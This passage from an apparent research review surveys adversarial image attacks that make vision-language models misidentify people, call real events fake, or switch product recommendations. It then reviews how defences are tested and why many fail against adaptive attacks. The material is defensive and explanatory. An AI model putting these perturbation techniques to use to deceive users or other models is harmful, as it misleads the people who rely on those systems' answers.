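| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |

The researchers left out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which decline to identify people in photographs. The first column is stronger evidence than the second, which includes any photographs that a model would not have recognised even unaltered. Success varied with the traits the two people shared, such as gender and race. Two portraits also resemble each other more than two random photographs do, which may have made these swaps easier than most.

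The researchers also used the phrase "fake news" as a target. They altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events towards it and asked six models whether the events were real. The share of answers that called the events fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for a Gemini 3 model. In another example, all six models preferred the better of two watches, but all six switched after the researchers altered the picture of the cheaper one towards a luxury watch. Each of these tests used only a few images, so the exact rates mean little.

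Text in the image made the attack harder. Attacks on pictures of medicine boxes, which have large printed names, needed a budget of 32/255. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, every model still answered correctly, probably because it could read the text. Long answers could also reveal the attack. In one case, a model named the wrong medicine in its warning, and an attentive user could compare that name with the one on the box.

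### Two-thirds success on newer models

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report the strongest results on more recent models in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. "MLLM" stands for multimodal large language model, which here means much the same as a vision-language model. Their attack matches groups of image patches as well as whole pictures, and varies the brightness and colour of the altered image during the search. In August 2026 they tried it on five commercial models, using the same 1,000 pairs of photographs for each and a budget of 16/255.

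| Model | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The new attack averaged 66.7%. All three companies have since released newer models, so these figures do not measure how vulnerable the latest models are.

The success rates also depend on a generous definition of success. Each model described both the altered image and the target image, and GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. GPT-4o's instructions defined scores from 0.5 to 0.7 as meaning that the descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or lack some details. An average success rate of 66.7% therefore means that the models described roughly the attacker's intended subject about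 two-thirds of the time.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, May 2026) shows how much the threshold matters. It reports results at four thresholds for a different attack, with the same budget and the same kind of judge.

| Model | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
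| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 72.9% | 57.3% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |

The same altered images thus give a success rate of 94% at a threshold of 0.3 and 12% at 0.9, and neither figure is a good summary. At 0.3, descriptions that share only a general theme count as a match. A match at 0.9 requires nearly identical meaning, and two descriptions of the same unaltered photograph might not always meet that standard. Scoring such pairs would show how much of the drop at 0.9 is due to the attack and how much to ordinary variation in wording.

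Keyword counts show more clearly that the attack usually conveys part of the target but seldom the whole scene. Yuan and colleagues took up to three nouns from the description of each target and looked for them in the description of the altered image. On GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, at least one noun appeared in 73% to 92% of cases, but all of them appeared in only 20% to 28%.

The judge can also count successes that the attack did not cause. Four older attacks succeeded on at most 2% of images for five open models, but on 9% to 16% for a sixth, Gemma 3, and on 4% to 10% even at the threshold of 0.9. This is possibly because Gemma sometimes gave the same vague reply to both images, which the judge would score as a close match. Reporting the score for unaltered images would reveal this error.

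### Do closed models share the surrogates' encoders?

The simplest explanation for transfer is that closed models contain the same encoders as the surrogates, or similar ones. Many open vision-language models use CLIP or something like it, and an attack on a shared encoder would in effect be a white-box attack. Nobody outside the companies can check this directly, but the pattern of successful attacks provides some evidence.

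When Yuan and colleagues used a single CLIP model as the surrogate instead of their usual three, attack success fell from 44.5% to 6% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. Attacking one encoder should be enough if the closed model contains that exact encoder, so these models probably do not use it, at least in its public form. The benefit of adding surrogates suggests that the closed encoders resemble the open ones without being copies.

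Results on open models, whose encoders are known, also suggest that attacks can transfer between encoder families. Using only CLIP surrogates, Yuan and colleagues succeeded on 57% to 87% of images for five of six open models, although the six include encoders from other families. The exception was again Gemma 3, at 28%. Jia and colleagues used a small InternVL3 model as one of their surrogates and had success rates of 91% and 87% on two larger models from that family. Their rates on four models from other families were 82% to 89%, so belonging to a surrogate's family gave little advantage.

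The encoders more likely share a set of learned features. This would also explain why attacks improve when they discard what is specific to the surrogates. In a test on 100 pairs and six slightly older commercial models, Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded 85.5% of the time with its variations in brightness and colour, and 67.5% without them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, stress how much encoders differ because of their designs, sizes and training. They argue that a search aimed at a target's fine detail from the start gets stuck on details that matter only to the surrogates, so their search starts with a coarse version of the target.

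Reasoning before answering does not correct the error. Yuan and colleagues found almost the same attack success rates with models' reasoning modes switched on: 46.1% for GPT-5.4, 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. A mistake in the encoder would explain this, because the language model would then reason from tokens that already represent the wrong thing.

As with classifiers, thin training coverage does not explain why different models make the same mistake. The agreement is even more striking here, because a free-form description can be wrong in many more ways than a class label. Fragile features that the models share, such as those Ilyas and colleagues described, are a better explanation.

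Some of the shared features may be robust and visible. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues noticed that attacks on CLIP models tend to produce faint shapes that people can see, and they suggest that this may partly explain why the attacks transfer so well. If so, a closed model that identifies the target is detecting a weak but real picture of it.

### Whether people would notice

As the budget increases, attacks on closed models succeed much more often, and people are also more likely to see the change. The table shows Yuan and colleagues' average success rate on three closed models alongside results from Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, in which people compared an original photograph with an altered one.

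| Budget | Success on closed models | People who answered "different" |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% | 11% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% | Not tested |
| 32/255 | 80.0% | Not tested |

The comparison is rough, since people sometimes answered "different" even for identical photographs, and the altered ones came from attacks on hardened classifiers. It still suggests that the usual budget for attacks on closed models, 16/255, is well above the largest change people reliably miss. The three altered images that Jia and colleagues display have an average SSIM of only about 0.77. Shifting an image can make its SSIM misleadingly low, but these images were not shifted, so the low score probably reflects visible noise.

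Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues acknowledge that their changes are "not fully imperceptible", even at 4/255 or 8/255, particularly in high-resolution pictures. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* describes its changes at 13/255 as hardly visible, without testing this on people. Its largest budget, 51/255, could alter a pixel by a fifth of its range. Of the budgets used in 2026, only 1/255 to 4/255 can reasonably count as imperceptible to most viewers.

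When changes to an image are limited to 4/255, an attacker with the model's parameters can often make it say the image contains an object that isn't there, but an attacker working through surrogates rarely succeeds. In one exception, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered a picture of an expensive smartwatch within that limit to resemble a toy, and most of the six models tested then recommended its cheaper rival. Attackers who target a closed model may not need the changes to be invisible, because a shopper or a reader on social media sees only the altered picture and, without the original for comparison, can mistake slight graininess for poor compression.

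## Defences and how their robustness is tested

Developers who call a hardened model robust may mean any of three things. The model may have withstood certain attacks, though it might not withstand the next one. It may have withstood an adaptive attack, which someone designed with full knowledge of the defence. Or it may have a certificate, the only one of the three that is a proof, which rules out every harmful change within a stated budget, including changes nobody has thought of. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack defeats a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

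### Defences that hide the gradient

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can look strong merely because its gradient is useless. For example, if a program rounds every pixel value before the classifier reads it, the score changes in jumps and the slope is zero everywhere else, so PGD has no direction to follow. The images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can look for them in another way.

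Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a certificate. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets of the original papers.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30% with an attack that kept the encoding when computing the model's answer but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy in the same study, so the encoding had made the model less robust.

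Randomness can hide a gradient too. Another defence resized and padded each image at random, so the gradient for one random choice was little help in attacking the next. Its inventors thought an attack covering many more of the choices would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of choices, and the model's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Gradients can also become useless when a defence runs a network many times in a row, because the gradient of a long calculation tends to shrink towards zero or grow extremely large.

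The researchers listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient:

- A single gradient step fools the model more often than many steps do.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack success rate.

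Thermometer encoding had shown one of these signs from the start. Adversarial examples made on another model reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the inventors' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

Other researchers began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of these signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the list does not cover every case, so a defence can pass all five checks and still owe its apparent strength to hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues had given the same warning, and they hold that any proposal for a defence must include an adaptive attack.

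### AutoAttack

Testers can also overestimate robustness by choosing poor settings for a good attack. To prevent this, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when the loss stops rising. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradient, so hiding the gradient does not stop it.

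One of the PGD versions uses a new loss, because the usual one gives almost no gradient when a network is very confident. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 changes none of its answers, but it can make the computer round the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model on which PGD hardly worked until they divided the logits by a constant. Their loss divides one difference between logits by another:

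$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Scaling all the logits by a constant factor multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so the factor cancels.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence. RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate of its robust accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

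AutoAttack runs the same four attacks against every defence, so it is not adaptive. This matters most for defences that add random steps or adjust the model to each image, because a fixed attack may not account for the randomness or the adjustments.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that does not depend on any particular attack. It turns an ordinary classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$ that takes a vote. To label an image $x$, a program makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise to every pixel value, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer:

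$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta$ is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives exactly how far an attacker must move $x$ before the vote can change.

Suppose there are two labels, and $f$ assigns label A to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to $x$ shifts every copy by $\delta$, which may move some of them from the region where $f$ outputs A to the region where it outputs the other label. A's share falls the most if the boundary between the regions is flat and perpendicular to $\delta$, with the A region on the side $\delta$ points away from and containing a share $p_A$ of the original copies.

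Let $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ be the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the centre, that has a share $p$ of the curve's area below it. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. In this worst case, the border is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ away from $x$. A perturbation of that length towards the border moves the centre of the cloud onto it, so half the copies fall on each side and the vote is tied. With any shorter perturbation, A still wins.

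With more labels, the winner also has to stay ahead of the runner-up, which may gain votes as the winner loses them. If the winner's probability is at least $p_A$ and no other label's is above $p_B$, the answer cannot change for any perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 99% and 1%, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 produces a change of length 12.2, more than ten times the radius. If the attacker changes every value by the same amount, the certificate covers changes of only about 0.76/255 per value, less than one step in an ordinary image file. It covers larger changes if the attacker alters fewer values, such as 9/255 on 1,000 of them.

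The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. Noise of 0.5 on every value has a length of about 194, or 167 times the radius. The classifier therefore has to recognise heavily degraded pictures, which lowers its accuracy. The table gives results for ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

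| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Smoothing is also slow, because nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by running the network on many noisy copies of the input. The certificate then holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. At that level, even if all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, we can conclude only that $p_A$ is above about 99.3%, so the radius cannot exceed 1.23 with noise of 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to about 1.9.

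The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. It applies to the vote rather than the original classifier, and to one image at a time. It does not cover changes that are large in ℓ2 norm but hard to see, such as shifting a detailed photograph by one pixel. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger guarantee is possible from $f$'s probabilities alone, because for every larger perturbation, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer.

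*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that researchers have since extended smoothing to regions of other shapes, but have also proved negative results about the method. Cohen and colleagues are more hopeful about large images, because these stay recognisable under stronger noise than small ones, so the certified radius can grow with resolution.

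### Purification and detection

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation from an image before classification. It has to estimate the original image, which a program that deletes characters from text does not need to do.

PixelDefend, another 2018 defence, purified each input by using an image generator to find a more probable image within the perturbation budget. Its inventors argued that adversarial examples lie mainly where natural images are rare, which is close to the idea of a blind spot. They measured 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but they did not attack the purifier and classifier together, because the gradient vanished over the purifier's long calculation and the attack would have needed too much computation. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient, and their attack reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not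 make it more robust.

A similar defence, Defense-GAN, replaced each handwritten digit with a close match produced by its generator. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the generator could produce, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. This finding counts against the view that adversarial examples always lie away from natural images, although the generator's images only approximate natural ones. The actual defence was imperfect and altered the adversarial examples slightly, so the researchers had to use a different attack against it, which succeeded 45% of the time.

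An adaptive test of a purifier therefore has to attack the whole system, using an approximate gradient for any step that lacks a useful one and averaging over any random choices.

A detector flags images that look adversarial without changing them. An adaptive test searches for a perturbation that fools the classifier and also keeps the detector's score below the alarm threshold. Some detectors fail even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Under such an attack, one detector that Athalye and colleagues examined missed adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence.

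In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) describe a detector for CLIP-style models. It compares each image with 70 general phrases about things such as animals, vehicles and food, and summarises the pattern of similarities in 43 numbers. Some of these measure how much the pattern changes when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or changed in contrast. A small network then classifies the image as adversarial or not.

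The table shows CIFAR-10 results as AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial image higher than a random clean one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Attack | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker targets the detector |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.9% | 82.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner's | 99.6% | 78.6% |
| Warping the image | 99.9% | 76.9% |

The columns come from separate experiments, so the differences are approximate. The detector still did better than four older ones, which averaged 66% to 69% when attackers targeted them. But an AUC of around 80% is too low for most uses, since the detector would either miss many attacks or raise many false alarms.

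False alarms are a problem even when the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, the detector caught 92.9% of PGD examples. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, it would raise more than 50 false alarms for every attack it caught. The detector also takes about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for a simple check of the model's confidence.

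### Hardened encoders for vision-language models

Adversarially training a whole vision-language model takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually harden only the image encoder. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a CLIP encoder on perturbed images, keeping each perturbed image's embedding close to both the original encoder's embedding of the clean image and the embedding of its caption. They then put the new encoder into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the language part.

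| Task and budget | Original encoder | Hardened encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images, unaltered | 76.4% | 57.4% |
| Classifying images, 2/255 | 0.0% | 38.9% |
| Classifying images, 4/255 | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| Answering questions, unaltered | 55.3% | 47.5% |
| Answering questions, 2/255 | 2.5% | 30.1% |
| Answering questions, 4/255 | 0.4% | 24.5% |

The classification figures are averages over 11 datasets and the others over four. The hardened encoder adds no computation when the model answers a question, but the loss of 19 points on unaltered images is a large drawback for a general-purpose encoder. An earlier method, FARE, had already achieved most of the gain, scoring within 1.5 points of the new method on all four measures of accuracy under attack.

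The classification test used AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, and the attacker appears to have had full access to the hardened encoder. It is less clear what the attacker knew in the question-answering test. One figure caption describes perturbing images to fool LLaVA with its original encoder and then swapping in the hardened one, which would be a much easier test for the defence to pass.

A comparison in *T-VSS* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters which model an attack targets. Another hardened encoder had an accuracy of 33.4% on unaltered images and 32.2% on images altered to fool ordinary CLIP, but only 12.3% when, it seems, the attack targeted the hardened encoder itself. LLaVA's accuracy on questions fell from 47.5% to 30.1% at a perturbation size of 2/255, in a test that looks more like a direct attack.

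### Rephrasing the question

A defence can also change the question instead of the image. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) had a language model rephrase each question in five ways and split each version into three simpler questions. The vision-language model answered all 15, and the system combined the answers by vote. The method needs no access to the model's parameters, so it also works with closed models.

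The defence raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy against PGD at 2/255 from 44.5% to 75.4% on VQA-v2, a set of questions about photographs, and from 24.8% to 57.0% on ImageNet-D, a set of generated pictures of objects. Accuracy on unaltered images did not fall, and on ImageNet-D it rose by 13 points, so part of the gain under attack reflects better answers in general. Time per question rose from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds, although a lighter version that skips the simpler questions took 5.5 seconds.

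Xu and colleagues did run adaptive attacks, which averaged the loss over different rephrasings, different simpler questions, or both. Accuracy fell by at most 5 points, but there are several reasons to doubt that these attacks were strong:

- The attack that allowed for both kinds of change left 74% accuracy on VQA-v2, while those that allowed for only one left 72% and 70%. An attacker who takes more of the defence into account should do at least as well.
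- Raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered the undefended model's accuracy only from 45% to 39%. This is close to one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs.
- Wang and colleagues attacked the same undefended model on VQA-v2 at 2/255 and left it with 7.7%. They may have used different questions or scoring, since their figures for unaltered images also differ, but the gap is very large.

The defence also seems poorly suited to attacks on the image encoder. Every rephrased question goes to the model with the same altered image, so a mistake in the encoder can spoil all 15 answers. Rephrasing should help mainly when the perturbation depends on the exact wording of the question. In a test with images made on a separate image encoder, the defence added only 4 points on each dataset, but those images had done little damage without it, so a strong encoder attack would be a better test.

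### Steering the embedding at test time

Jang and colleagues correct the image's embedding without changing CLIP's parameters. Their method, T-VSS, makes 63 slightly altered copies of an image and embeds them along with the original. It then looks for a single shift that, applied to all 64 embeddings, makes CLIP more certain of its answers. The shift is limited to the few directions in which the copies' embeddings differ most from the original's. The method takes about 0.4 seconds per image with a small encoder.

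In their main tests, the attacker knew CLIP's parameters but not the defence. They also attacked T-VSS and two other recent defences, R-TPT and TTP, with full knowledge of each. R-TPT adjusts the text that CLIP compares with the image, and TTP adds a computed border to the image. The table gives accuracy at 4/255 on flowers and textures, with CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder.

| Defence | Flowers, defence unknown | Flowers, defence known | Textures, defence unknown | Textures, defence known |
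|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | 44.6% | 0.0% | 32.8% | 2.1% |
| TTP | 47.2% | 0.9% | 36.0% | 1.3% |
| T-VSS | 50.6% | 4.0% | 37.4% | 7.2% |

All three defences almost completely failed when the attacker knew about them. T-VSS did better with another encoder at a much smaller budget of 1/255, where it kept 40.1% on flowers and 26.7% on textures, while TTP kept 1.5% and 4.4%. Jang and colleagues deserve credit for publishing a test so damaging to their own method, but they report it in the supplement as a limitation and take their headline results from the easier test.

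### Whether progress has stalled

Alex Robey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks progress has flattened, with no significant breakthrough in five years. In *When Images Fool AI Models*, published in Communications of the ACM, he says the problem is hard partly because classifiers are so sensitive to noise, and partly because chatbots have too many uses to control for them all.

The record of failed defences supports him. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues described the mistake of testing a defence with an attack that isn't adapted to it. The same mistake still produced impressive figures for vision-language models in 2026. The leading method is still adversarial training, which dates from 2014.

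Measured robustness has improved a great deal. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 45.8% in 2017 to 75.28% in 2024, even though the 2024 figure comes from AutoAttack, a stronger test than the one used in 2017. Adversarial training has also spread to ImageNet and to the encoders of vision-language models. During adversarial training, robustness often peaks partway through and then declines. Robey reports that his team's version avoids this decline, and he describes the result as "a continual improvement in robustness". This is a useful refinement, though the robustness it achieves is only comparable to that of the older method.

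Researchers disagree mostly about what counts as progress. More data, larger networks and better training have steadily raised scores on fixed benchmarks, but no new idea has come close to solving the problem of adversarial examples.

Robey also hopes that several imperfect defences together will be strong enough, because each may cover gaps in the others. Communications of the ACM compares them to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Athalye and colleagues are less optimistic, and cite earlier work in which combined defences were usually not much stronger than the best one alone. Layers may still stop attackers who don't know about all of them, but only an adaptive attack on the whole stack can show whether they would stop an attacker who does.

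### Reading a robustness claim

In its main result, T-VSS raises CLIP's average accuracy under attack from 0% to 45.8% with the ViT-B/16 encoder. How to interpret this increase depends on five details.

The budget is 4/255 per pixel value, small enough that most people would miss the change. The same paper reports a higher score, 48.5%, for a different encoder, but at a budget of only 1/255, so the higher score doesn't show that the second encoder is more robust.

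The attack is PGD with 100 steps, a serious test of an ordinary classifier. Jang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on the flower images, and T-VSS kept 45.1% accuracy.

Both attacks targeted CLIP without the defence, so they don't show how well the defence resists an attacker who knows about it, even though AutoAttack is considered a strong test. When the attack took the steering into account, accuracy on flowers fell to 4.0%. Even that figure may overstate the defence's robustness, because the attack estimated each gradient from a single random run of the defence, and averaging over several runs might have worked better.

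Results varied widely across the eight test datasets. T-VSS kept 81.5% on everyday objects but 7.5% on satellite images, a difference that is not visible in the average. The defence-aware attack covered only two of the eight datasets.

Clean accuracy is 60.4%, compared with 61.4% for CLIP alone, so the defence only slightly reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The clean figures also show a problem with the attack. On pictures of aircraft, T-VSS scored 24.3% without an attack and 24.4% under attack, but accuracy under the worst allowed change can never exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged. Another recent defence, DBD, scored 90.4% on unaltered images of everyday objects and 98.8% under attack, which suggests that it was using traces of the attack to find the right answer.

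T-VSS restores about three-quarters of CLIP's accuracy on images altered by up to 4/255 to fool CLIP alone, but very little when the attacker knows about the defence.
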